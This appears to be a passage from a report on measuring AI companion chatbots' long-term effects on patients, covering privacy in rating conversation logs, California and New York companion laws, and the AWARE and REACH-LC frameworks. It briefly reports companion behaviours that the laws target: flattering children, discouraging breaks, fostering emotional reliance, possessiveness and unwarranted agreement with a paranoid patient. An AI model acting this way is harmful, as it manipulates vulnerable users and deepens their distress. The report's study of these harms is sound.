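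Participants in *AI-Wrapped* could delete anything before the analysis, software removed names and contact details, and the project kept only the results. People still hesitated to take part, partly because they worried about being judged. A log of companion use is more sensitive than most because it may describe trauma, sex, medication and thoughts of suicide, and it contains the secrets of other people who never agreed to take part.

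Protecting patients' privacy can make the rating less accurate. If a man deletes the messages that mention his treatment for paranoia, a rater can no longer tell that his AI companion should have doubted his story about the neighbours. Researchers could run the judge inside a hospital's secure system and keep only the weekly scores, but then nobody could check its mistakes later. As a reasonable compromise, trained raters could read the flagged messages and a small random sample before the hospital deletes the log on a fixed date. Karnam and colleagues promised to delete their logs within three years of the project's end.

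Mitchell and colleagues recommend "dynamic consent" for long studies, which means asking participants to consent again as the study goes on instead of relying on one signature. This matters especially for patients, because someone who agreed while well may feel differently after a relapse. The team also needs a plan in case a rater finds a recent message about suicide.

With a patient's consent, a company could calculate the climate scores itself and send them to the hospital without releasing any messages. Outside raters would still have to check a sample, because the company would be rating its own product.

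### What the law makes companies measure

California and New York both regulate companion chatbots, but neither state makes companies measure what happens to users over months.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year and describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. They must use "evidence-based methods" to measure such thoughts. The report may include only this information, and nothing about individual users.

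A yearly count of referrals is hard to interpret, because a high count could mean that an app has many users in distress, that it detects distress well, or that it is popular. Shi and colleagues criticise the law for targeting isolated interactions when the risk lies in how people change over time. They want large companies to publish independent audits of whether heavy use for emotional support goes with more loneliness and less human contact. Such audits would be an improvement, but we would learn little about climate from them if they recorded only the amount of use.

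A second Californian law comes closer. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported it. The law applies to users under 18, and its main duties begin in July 2027 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

Companies will have to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from flattering children excessively, discouraging them from taking breaks, claiming a special understanding of them or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. These behaviours overlap heavily with possessiveness and unwarranted agreement. By default, companions will not carry memories from one conversation to the next, and children will be limited to one hour per session and two hours a day. Companies can turn memory on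 by default for users aged 16 and 17 only if they have safeguards to stop it from weakening other protections, which implies that a long history can make a chatbot less safe.

Companies must also assess the risks before they release a new or substantially changed companion, and submit to independent audits. But the law does not require anyone to follow a child over time or count how often the banned behaviour occurs. Two hours a day still allows 730 hours a year. Audit reports that reach the attorney general are confidential, although GovBuddy says the attorney general will publish an annual report on the audits from 2028. When a company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must keep the records that indicate self-harm for at least three years. To study conversational climate, researchers would also need the ordinary messages from the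 months before.

New York's law took effect in November 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (AGORA, 2025) requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Companies must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and every three hours if it continues. The law does not require companies to measure or report anything.

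New York's definition of an AI companion may miss much companion use because it might not cover general assistants, which most companion users rely on. To qualify, a system must remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help are exempt.

### AWARE and REACH-LC

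A study that recruits patients needs to find out which of them use companions. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* gives clinicians questions for this. The name stands for AI use, why, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. A clinician might ask which tools a patient uses and how often, how it feels to be unable to use them, and whether AI has influenced decisions about medication. The framework suggests recording the answers in some detail, because a note containing only "uses ChatGPT" is of little use to the next doctor.

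Most of AWARE's questions are about the patient, but one is about whether AI has responded to the patient's beliefs differently from how other people have. The answer could reveal unwarranted agreement. Researchers could add a question about what the companion says when the patient wants to leave. Nobody has validated AWARE. Its developers, a group of mostly Canadian psychiatrists led by Alexandre Hudon, based it on their reading of the literature and say it is not a screening test or a way to predict risk.

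REACH-LC (Relational Evaluation of AI in Clinical Horizons – Long Conversation) is a plan for testing chatbots over several sessions. Under the *REACH-LC Proposal*, testers would record different types of failure, how promptly a chatbot directs someone to help, and whether it keeps the relationship safe throughout. Experts would first agree on the criteria over several rounds of consultation, and pilot tests would begin in psychiatric care for older people. The proposal reports no results. The tests would also assess only the chatbot's behavior, so even a successful pilot would not show whether people whose chatbots score badly are more likely to relapse.
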